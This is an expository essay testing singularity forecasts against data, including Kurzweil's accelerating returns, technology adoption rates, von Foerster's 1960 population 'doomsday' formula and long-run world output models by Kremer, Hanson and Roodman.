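Kurzweil's law holds only if other technologies also improve quickly. In 2013 Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from chemicals to aeroplanes, by using the data available at each past date to predict later prices. An exponential fall over time, as in Moore's law, described costs well. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did slightly better.

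The two rules are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20% and production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year. But if Wright's law is correct, the fall depends on people continuing to buy more, and costs will stop falling exponentially when production stops growing exponentially.

Rates of improvement differ widely between technologies. In 2021, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee estimated how fast 1,757 fields of technology were improving from patterns in patent citations. More than 80% of the fields improved by less than 25% a year. The estimates ranged from 2% for devices that treat hair and wrinkles to 216% for a field of online information systems, which correspond to performance doubling every 35 years and about every seven months. The fastest fields relied mainly on software.

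Kurzweil's own examples show the same spread. He writes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by 99.997% since 2005, which means it halved about every fourteen months. He told Science Friday that solar cells had become 99.7% cheaper since 1975, but that means their cost halved only about every six years.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* complained that Kurzweil illustrates solar progress with the total amount installed instead of the power each dollar buys. Total installation can grow exponentially because governments subsidise it, even if the panels improve slowly. Kurzweil gave both figures in the Science Friday interview.

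A fast-improving technology also matters less to the economy as it gets cheaper, unless people buy much more of it. Readers on Econlib made this point in 2005. One asked whether oil, basic medical care and housing had become cheaper since 1970, as computers had. Another expected the highest prices to go to whatever nobody could reproduce cheaply. Suppose a household spends half its income on computing and half on care, and always buys the two in the same proportions. If computing became free and the price of care stayed the same, the household could afford at most twice as much of both.

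Kurzweil replies that his critics look at single technologies, while he describes the whole succession of them. He also argues that more and more fields are turning into information technology, and in 2024 he gave biology as an example. Moderna chose the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days, and the AI system AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins, compared with about 170,000 that laboratories had worked out. These are large gains in a field where he had predicted them.

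But the vaccine took two days to design and eleven more months to test and approve. The slow part was injecting thousands of people and waiting to see who fell ill, which cheap computing does little to shorten. Kurzweil hopes that simulated trials will eventually replace human ones. That would require models of the whole body good enough for regulators to trust.

His record outside computing fits the critics' view better. In 2006 he expected nanotechnology to mature first, in about 2025, and human-level AI to follow in 2029. In *The Six Epochs* he wrote that devices in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. AI has roughly matched his schedule, but nobody has built such a device.

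At a conference in 2003, James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil expected them in five to ten years and thought they would work by blocking a gene in fat cells. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, later than Kurzweil expected but decades before Watson's date. Semaglutide works differently, by reducing appetite.

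Kurzweil has also narrowed his claim. In 2001 he applied the law of accelerating returns to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In 2024 he applied it to information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The narrower claim has far better evidence, but it leads to a general singularity only if computing removes the bottlenecks in all other technologies.

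### How quickly people adopt new technology

Kurzweil also measures the pace of technological change by adoption times. He says the telephone took fifty years to reach a quarter of Americans, and the mobile phone took seven. If people adopt each new technology faster than the last, inventions will affect daily life sooner.

The measured adoption time depends heavily on the start date. American mobile phone subscriptions passed a quarter of the population in 1998. This was 15 years after the first commercial cellular network in the United States, 25 years after the first call from a handheld mobile phone, and 52 years after the first commercial car telephones. A figure of seven years requires a start date of about 1991. Adoption of the early telephone, by contrast, is usually measured from Alexander Graham Bell's patent of 1876.

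Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn avoided some of this problem in their 2010 study, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by applying one method to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They compared countries' usage curves to estimate how long after its invention each technology reached each country. The average lag was 45 years, but recent technologies spread much faster, with lags falling from about 120 years for steamships to less than ten for the internet. A list of recent technologies tends to favour short lags because it does not yet include those that will take a century to spread, but the decline is too large for this to explain all of it.

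Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, spread faster than earlier computer technologies by the usual measure. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three.

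Adoption times also depend on the chosen start date. The three economists count the personal computer from IBM's 1981 model, although hobbyists could buy one in 1975, and the internet from 1995, although the web opened to the public in 1991. If generative AI starts with GPT-3 in 2020 instead of ChatGPT in 2022, it took four years to reach 40%.

The rapid spread is nevertheless real, and it supports one of Kurzweil's premises. Electricity companies had to run wires to every house, but anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT because the network already existed from earlier technologies. Only products delivered over that network have this advantage. Modern electric cars have been on sale since about 2010 and still make up only a few per cent of cars on American roads.

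### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, people's first use of those products, and the products' spread through the economy. Invention can be very fast, but they think the spread takes decades because firms have to reorganise their work, employees have to learn new jobs, and lawmakers have to decide who is liable for mistakes. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

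They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in a study at one hospital system. Hospitals can discover such failures only through careful trials with real patients, however quickly the underlying AI improves.

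Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the adoption figures. Most of the 40% used generative AI only occasionally, so it assisted with just 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. It also cost little or nothing to try, whereas a personal computer was expensive in the early 1980s. They think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did when measured by hours of use. A year later, Bick and his colleagues estimated that the share of working hours had grown rapidly but was still only 5.7%.

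Much of the evidence from 2026 fits their argument. American productivity is growing at an ordinary postwar rate. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools have increased the amount of code programmers produce far more than the amount of finished software they release, because people still have to review the code. Software needs no factories or clinical trials, so other industries are likely to have worse bottlenecks.

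The strongest evidence against them also comes from software. Programmers changed how they worked within a year or two, whereas factory owners took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Mathematics is another exception, since a proof is finished once somebody has checked it, and no company has to reorganise first. The same may be true of AI companies, which can use their own systems for research without waiting for customers or regulators.

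Driverless taxis show how the two speeds combine. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a paid, fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Most Americans still could not order a driverless taxi in 2026. Companies have had to expand one city at a time, with new vehicles, maps, tests and permits in each.

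## World population and the 1960 forecast for 2026

Records of computing costs go back little more than a century, but scholars have estimated the world's population as far back as 10,000 BCE. Before modern times, population was also a rough measure of technology, because better techniques mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. If a new plough let farmers in a valley grow 20% more grain, families ate better for a while and more of their children survived, until the valley had about 20% more people, each about as poor as before.

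World population is a flawed measure of technological change because it can fall without any loss of technology. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, but the survivors still knew how to farm. The measure also stops working when people respond to higher incomes by having smaller families. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot nevertheless fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

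### The equation

Let N be the number of people. Its growth per year is

dN/dt = aN

where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to catch. That produces an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

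Von Foerster and his students thought that people were different because they communicate. Animals mostly compete with one another, but people form coalitions, until the whole population is like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may be better at overcoming dangers and improving living conditions. They therefore let a rise with population:

a = a₀ × N^(1/m)

If m is 1, a population twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate, and total growth is proportional to the square of the population. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, and its solution has the form

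N = K / (t₀ − t)^m

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They called it doomsday.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their sources included encyclopedias, almanacs and a United Nations bulletin, and they left out estimates that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula typically missed the population estimates by about 7%. Its exponent, m, was estimated from the data rather than fixed at 1 in advance, and came out at 0.99 with a stated error of 0.009. An exponent of about 1 means that the population doubles whenever the time left until doomsday halves.

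Von Foerster and colleagues took the close fit as evidence that technology keeps up with population growth. People had always found ways to feed their growing numbers, for a hundred generations and through several technological revolutions, and von Foerster and colleagues were confident that this would continue for at least three more generations. They concluded that the pessimists were wrong to expect famine and that our great-great-grandchildren would instead "be squeezed to death".

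### Friday the thirteenth

The formula gives a date of 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way, so the range runs from 2021 to 2032. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The historian Alan MacEachern points out in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he knew how to hold an audience. Von Foerster's papers show that he and his coauthors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death but changed the verb to the funnier "squeeze".

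Some of the paper's reasoning is less convincing than the date it forecast. The paper argued that the forecast was fairly safe because it went only 4% beyond the last data point, measured in calendar years from the year 0 to 1958. But by the paper's own formula, the population had doubled only about five times in those 1,958 years and would double infinitely many times in the remaining 69. The paper also extended the curve backwards, for fun, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

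### When the forecast failed

The table compares the formula with later estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

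For the start of 2026, the formula gives about 200 billion people. Spread over all the world's land, they would be only slightly more crowded than the people of Bangladesh are now, so nearly all the crowding would come in the final months before the predicted date. The actual population is about 8.3 billion. This is already enough to reject the forecast, because even with 2032, the latest date in the stated range, the formula would give more than 30 billion today.

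For about thirty years after 1960, world population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby reported in the same journal that population was still above the prediction. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

However, the pattern behind the formula had broken down much earlier. The world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and then fell, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. Growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula predicted, which put the population above the forecast. Actual growth dropped below the formula's rate only in the mid-1970s, and the forecast took almost twenty more years to catch up with the actual population. In 1987 the total still made the forecast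 look accurate, although growth had been slowing for two decades.

This also explains why researchers give different dates for the break. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) used growth rates to date it to about 1966. In charts of total population, it appears in the 1990s.

### Why it failed

Population growth sped up in the mid-twentieth century because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies lowered death rates while birth rates stayed high. In 1950 there were about 37 births and 20 deaths a year for every thousand people. The global birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

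In 1960, women had about five children on average. In 2026, the forecast's doomsday year, the average has probably fallen below the level that keeps a population constant in the long run, a little over two, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). The population is still growing because people live longer and the large generations born earlier are now having children. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde finds that the decline is concentrated in poor and middle-income countries. He and Patrick Norrick attribute it to modern life, which has made it easy to have no children and hard to have a third.

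Cohen concluded that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but not quite of the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or the average family to a little over two children, which is almost exactly what happened. Von Foerster and his coauthors had expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and the measures they listed were laws and heavy taxes on large families. China's government did use force to limit births, but birth rates also fell steeply in countries such as Brazil, where the state never limited family size.

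After reading about the forecast in November 1960, a middle-aged, unwillingly pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. MacEachern found her letter in von Foerster's archive, along with von Foerster's reply agreeing wholeheartedly.

### Whether the authors believed it

As the date approached, *Science* published *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, Javier Birchenall's retrospective on the formula's early success and later failure. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026) replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha reads von Foerster as expecting social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population in check, and as arguing mainly that past data can't predict the future of a system that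 adapts and regulates itself. When the two discussed the paper, von Foerster told Rocha that he wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

The original text supports Rocha in part. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had in the past two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed further conditions, including a cooperative world society, no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply. The original text also proposes a way to prevent doomsday, which would be pointless if doomsday were inevitable.

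But von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that people would have to deliberately build a mechanism to regulate the population, and that without it the optimists could only hope for something to turn up. They also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. Von Foerster seriously defended the paper in print against its critics. When *Science* sent him one letter about it, he mistook it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, which he hastily revised on learning that the letter was a joke. His later explanation to Rocha is good evidence of what he wanted to achieve, but he may already have known by then how the forecast was turning out. He most likely expected growth to keep accelerating unless governments intervened, though he did not expect infinitely many people, and this milder forecast was also wrong.

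### A cancelled singularity

One argument starts from a loop that Korotayev also relies on, in which more people produce more inventions and the inventions feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer formalized this theory. Each cycle was faster than the last, so the world economy doubled in less and less time, on a path that led to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. If more people did mean more inventions, falling birth rates may have stopped this acceleration as well as population growth.

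Around 1960, the argument continues, people began spending extra wealth on machines and comfort instead of having more children. Machines such as tractors could replace farm workers but not inventors, so economic growth no longer sped up the growth in the number of inventors. The doubling time stopped shrinking, and falling birth rates had prevented the singularity. It could become possible again only if people found another way to turn money into researchers, which AI may provide.

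The timing fits, but falling birth rates are not the whole explanation, because population growth would soon have fallen behind the hyperbola anyway. If births had stayed at the 1950 level of 37 per thousand people and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.7% a year, a rate the formula passed in 2000. Larger families could have kept growth on the hyperbola only slightly longer. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, growth would be about 25% a year, which the formula passed at the end of 2022. The fall in birth rates therefore brought the end of hyperbolic growth forward by a few decades at most.

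A shortage of people is also not the whole explanation, because the number of researchers kept growing rapidly while each one's contribution to economic growth fell. The argument relies on the assumption that when population growth slows, so does growth in the number of inventors.

### New curves through the same numbers

Physicists have recently returned to the 1960 formula with better data. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko 2025) divides the past twelve thousand years into stages. From 10,000 BCE to about 3000 BCE, the population grew exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. (The abstract gives 2,080 years, but this seems to be a slip, since the paper's equations work only with 2,800.) Growth then accelerated gently until about 1700, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130.

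Around 1693 the pace of growth suddenly quadrupled. Yakovenko finds the fast hyperbola only from then on, whereas von Foerster had traced it back to the time of Christ. Yakovenko shows this by plotting one divided by the population (1/N) over time. For a hyperbola, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero on the date of the singularity. The line through the nineteenth- and twentieth-century figures reaches zero in 2030, but the points after 2000 bend away from it.

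Since the population can't be infinite, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that rounds off the top:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is 263 billion. Long before 2030, the 32² term hardly matters and the curve is almost a hyperbola. Near 2030 the term dominates, and the population peaks at 8.23 billion. He argues that growth should break off at this point because the time over which the population changes substantially shortens as a hyperbola approaches its singularity, but can't become much shorter than a human life.

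This gives a plausible reason for a slowdown, but the world's population is now about 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum, and the United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two late. The decline he forecasts is much less plausible than the peak. His curve is symmetrical, so it falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. To lose 2.4 billion people in 32 years, the world would need an average of 75 million more deaths than births each year. About 60 million people die each year now, and even if an ageing population raises the average to 80 million, people would have to stop having children almost completely. Nothing in the data points to such a fall, which results from the choice of a symmetrical formula.

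Others have fitted different curves to nearly the same figures. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use an equation that has the exponential, the S-curve and von Foerster's formula as special cases. The sign of one parameter determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as the population grows, and they find that this sign changed around 1970. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues use a hyperbola up to 1966 and a nearly straight line afterwards.

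| Curve | What it gives if nothing changes |
|---|---|
| Yakovenko | A peak of 8.2 billion in 2030 and 5.8 billion in 2062 |
| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues | About 15 billion in 2100 |
| Zaccone and Trachenko | 74 billion in 2260 |

All three match the past few decades well. (Zaccone and Trachenko regard their own figure as unsustainable, and they add a scenario in which a global crisis halves the population by 2064.)

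### What the good fit proved

Independent teams with much better data still find, as the 1960 fit did, that world population grew roughly hyperbolically for more than two centuries before the 1960s. Neither an exponential curve nor an S-curve describes that period, because the percentage growth rate rose with the population. This is what one would expect if larger populations were better at supporting themselves.

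Later estimates contradict the claim that the formula fits two thousand years of population data. For the year 1, it gives about 95 million people, while Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues put the population at roughly 200 million for several centuries around that time, and Yakovenko's curve gives about 190 million. The formula matched the figures in the reference books of 1960, but the figures for early history were educated guesses that may be wrong by half, so a typical error of 7% is weak evidence of accuracy. The newer fits are also less close than they appear. Without its rounded top, Yakovenko's hyperbola gives 3.5 billion people for 1960, half a billion too many.

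A good fit also can't identify the cause, and researchers have explained the same curve in different ways. Von Foerster credited cooperation. Yakovenko credits fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population between 1700 and 2000. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues credit the scientific method, noting that Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in 1687. Coal is a doubtful explanation for the start of the acceleration, since most of the people added in the eighteenth century lived in Asia, where steam engines were very rare. In China, maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas probably mattered more. Later, the spread of medicine lowered death rates in one country after another.

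The causes of population growth matter because some of them can work only once. Death rates can fall a long way, but not below zero. A forecaster in 1960 could have seen that limit by looking at births and deaths separately, but the 24 estimates recorded only total population, which doesn't show it.

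## World output over millennia and models of accelerating growth

World population has stopped accelerating, but world output could still accelerate, since people can become richer without becoming more numerous. World output is the value of everything people produce in a year, and economists have estimated it going back a million years. Some curves they have fitted to these estimates reach infinite output in the middle of this century. Critics reply that the figures before 1500 are too unreliable to support any particular curve.

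### How economists estimate ancient output

World output is the number of people multiplied by income per person, and for most of history nobody recorded either. Most long series take their population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six population datasets and concluded that all of them rest on educated guesswork. Authors usually adjust earlier authors' figures, so agreement between datasets is weak evidence that they are right.

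According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ threefold, even though they all use surviving census figures. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ twentyfold. According to the same post, McEvedy and Jones tended to assume exponential growth and chose numbers to match. If so, their numbers cannot show whether growth was exponential.

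The main source for income is the British economist Angus Maddison, who estimated world output for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. He put bare subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 prices. In 1998 Brad DeLong extended the series back to one million BCE by inferring income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of annual population growth. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held earlier, so if population grew 0.1 points faster in one ancient period than in another, he estimated annual income per person to be $117 higher.

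David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, criticises this step because DeLong took the relationship from a period when people were escaping subsistence and applied it to one when they could not. The results of DeLong's method also differ from Maddison's later estimates of income per person.

| Year | Maddison | DeLong's method |
|---|---|---|
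| 1 | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

In Maddison's figures, people became slightly poorer during the first thousand years AD, while DeLong's method makes them 22% richer. DeLong also published a version that multiplies growth between 1800 and 2000 by four, to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves out this adjustment because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. The Maddison Project, based at the University of Groningen, still updates Maddison's work, but Newberry found no reliable way to combine its regional figures into a world total.

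Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built his own series for world output. It starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people with an average income of $400, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. To fill the gaps between Maddison's early dates, he assumed income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

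Estimates of world output before the nineteenth century mostly reflect population. In Roodman's series, output rose about 460-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while population rose about 250-fold and income per person less than doubled. If the population figures are wrong, the output figures are wrong too, so a curve's fit to both series does not count as two independent tests.

### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

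The standard explanation of the acceleration comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His simplest model has three assumptions. One is that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. With technology A and N people, and with land contributing a third of output (which Kremer considers a generous estimate),

output = A × N^(2/3)

income per person = A / N^(1/3)

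He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until income falls back to subsistence. For income to stay constant, N^(1/3) must rise in proportion to A, so N rises in proportion to A³. Doubling A therefore multiplies the population by eight, and population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms.

Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas:

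growth rate of technology = g × N

where g is the average person's research productivity. Combining this with the previous step gives

growth rate of population = 3g × N

The percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people, which is the hyperbola that von Foerster and his students fitted in 1960.

The feedback loop between population and technology can survive even if ideas become harder to find, as long as better technology keeps producing more people. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and therefore a shrinking percentage, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^(2/3) instead of N. That rate still rises with population, so population in the model still reaches infinity at a finite date.

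Kremer argues that a country's wealth depends on the ideas it can use, wherever they come from, so comparing modern countries can't test his theory. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, because its schools and institutions let it use technology from the whole world. Kremer also says that poverty may make research less productive, which could explain two apparent counterexamples, China and India, which had enormous populations but low research productivity when he wrote.

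### Two tests of the theory

Kremer instead compared the growth rate of world population with its size over time. If his simplest model is right, the growth rate divided by population should be constant. The table shows this ratio, calculated from some of the figures he used.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth rate (%) per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
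| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.62 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

In the years shown from 1000 to 1960, the last column stays between 0.5 and 0.7 while population grows elevenfold. This consistency is impressive, although Kremer's full list also includes periods with no growth, such as the thirteenth century and the first half of the seventeenth. Before 1000, the column varies twentyfold, and the earliest farmers multiplied much faster than their small numbers would predict.

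To allow for this, researchers estimate an exponent B, which describes how strongly the growth rate depends on size:

growth rate = s × size^B

Here s is a constant, and B equals r − 1 in the general growth equation, so any B above 0 leads to a finite-time singularity. Roodman reports B estimates of 1.03 and 1.22 from two of Kremer's regressions.

Kremer's other test compares societies that could not learn from one another. When the last Ice Age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. Larger regions could hold more people, so they should have had more inventors, advanced faster and become more densely populated. In about 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. *More people, more ideas*, a blog post on Kremer's work, reports that population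 density increases with land area across all five regions. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes the two smallest regions, where the Tasmanians lived in isolation for 10,000 years until contact with the modern world destroyed their society, and the people of Flinders Island died out.

If size made no difference, the chance of five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120. But nineteenth-century estimates of Tasmania's original population ranged from 2,000 to 20,000, or 0.03 to 0.3 people per square kilometre, so Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which would change the order. The regions also differed in more than size. The Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, while much of Australia is desert. A larger area is likely to contain more plants and animals worth domesticating, so size could matter even if the number of inventors did not.

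### Hanson's eras

The economist Robin Hanson sees the same record as a series of eras, each with its own constant doubling time. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) uses DeLong's output estimates, with different population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE. His preferred equation has three eras.

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it became the largest part of output |
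|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks late because Hanson's equation lets eras overlap, and industry took over from farming very gradually. When he wrote, world output was doubling about every fifteen years, and he expected the doubling time to fall towards 6.3 years.

He extrapolated from past eras to the next one. Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If growth speeds up by one of these factors again, output will double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively. He estimated when the next era will begin by assuming that eras last for similar numbers of doublings. Different ways of counting the doublings gave ten dates between 1963 and 2162, five of them between 2032 and 2075. He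 concluded that the change would probably come within a century.

The forecasts for speed and date rest on only two earlier changes of era, or three if one follows Hanson in counting the growth of animal brains as the first era. His equation fits the data better than a simple hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% instead of 10%. But it has eight adjustable parameters, compared with three in von Foerster's formula, so it should fit better even if there were no distinct eras.

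Hanson also checked what his equations would have predicted in 1900. A simpler version with four eras predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. Growth has not sped up since 2000 as he expected. Output took nineteen years to double after 2000, by Roodman's figures. With DeLong's allowance for better goods, which Hanson's data include, the doubling would have taken about sixteen years, no faster than when Hanson wrote.

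Growth in separate eras could still lead to a singularity. If growth in each era were more than a hundred times as fast as in the last, and each era lasted for a similar number of doublings, the eras would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time.

### Fitting a singularity to world output

In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to both population and DeLong's output series. They dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as the date of an abrupt change in how the world economy grows. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, Korotayev found that output had followed a steeper hyperbola than population until the 1970s. Population was proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date of the singularity, and output to 1/(t₀ − t)².

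These curves are smooth, but history includes plagues, wars and lucky discoveries, whose effects last. If an epidemic kills the person who would have invented the wheel, everything that depends on the wheel comes later. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the hyperbola:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output and δ is a small constant loss from equipment wearing out and people forgetting skills. He estimated B at 0.55, so a doubling of output raises its growth rate by 46%. This is close to the value of B for Korotayev's curve, which is 0.5.

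Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories starting from the output of 2019. Output reaches infinity in nearly all of them, at a median date of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range covers uncertainty about the median, so the dates in individual histories spread more widely. When he started the data series a million years ago instead of in 10,000 BCE, the median became 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used ten-yearly or annual figures after 1950.

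He also tested the effect of errors in the ancient figures by raising or lowering them all by their estimated margins of error. This moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050, but the test doesn't show what happens if one ancient figure is too high and the next too low. Recent figures matter more. When he ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, so the projected date of infinite output was 28 years away in 2019, compared with 31 years away in 2000.

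### How well Roodman's model predicts

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tested the model by fitting it only to data from before each date, simulating what might come next, and checking where actual output fell among the simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The Industrial Revolution was spreading in these years, and three such results in a row would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

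Since then the errors have gone the other way, and all four results since 1990 are low. When Roodman fitted the model to the whole series, actual output also fell to a lower percentile at every observation from 1960 to 2019. With Roodman's estimates, a smooth hyperbola ending in 2047 implies growth of more than 6% in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026, but the world economy has been growing by about 3% a year. Davidson calculates in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

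The model also fails completely for income per person. When it is fitted to that series, the median simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE, because income barely changed for millennia and then rose rapidly.

Roodman nevertheless thinks that theory supports acceleration better than steady growth. Growth is steady in the standard economic model because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. He shows that growth accelerates if people invest in technology as they do in machines. For example, an economy might start with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, the extra labour, equipment and skills double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. If they invest four times as much in the next generation, each input triples, from 2 to 6. Output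 then grows ninefold (3 × 3), from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the previous generation.

### Whether the early data can show acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, questioned whether growth had accelerated steadily. He accepted that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition, spread over a few centuries, would explain the record at least as well. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

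Holding the population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, and varying only the figure for the year 1, shows how much depends on that one number.

| Population in year 1 | Doubling time before year 1 | Doubling time from year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,800 years | 1,100 years |
| 230 million | 1,700 years | 1,700 years |
| 300 million | 1,600 years | 3,000 years |

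With the first figure, which Kremer used, growth accelerated long before industrialization. With the second, growth was exponential, and with the third, it slowed. The third is the United Nations' figure, which Newberry could not trace to its source. A series may list twenty population estimates for dates before 1500, but if they were derived from one another, the case for early acceleration can depend on a single guess.

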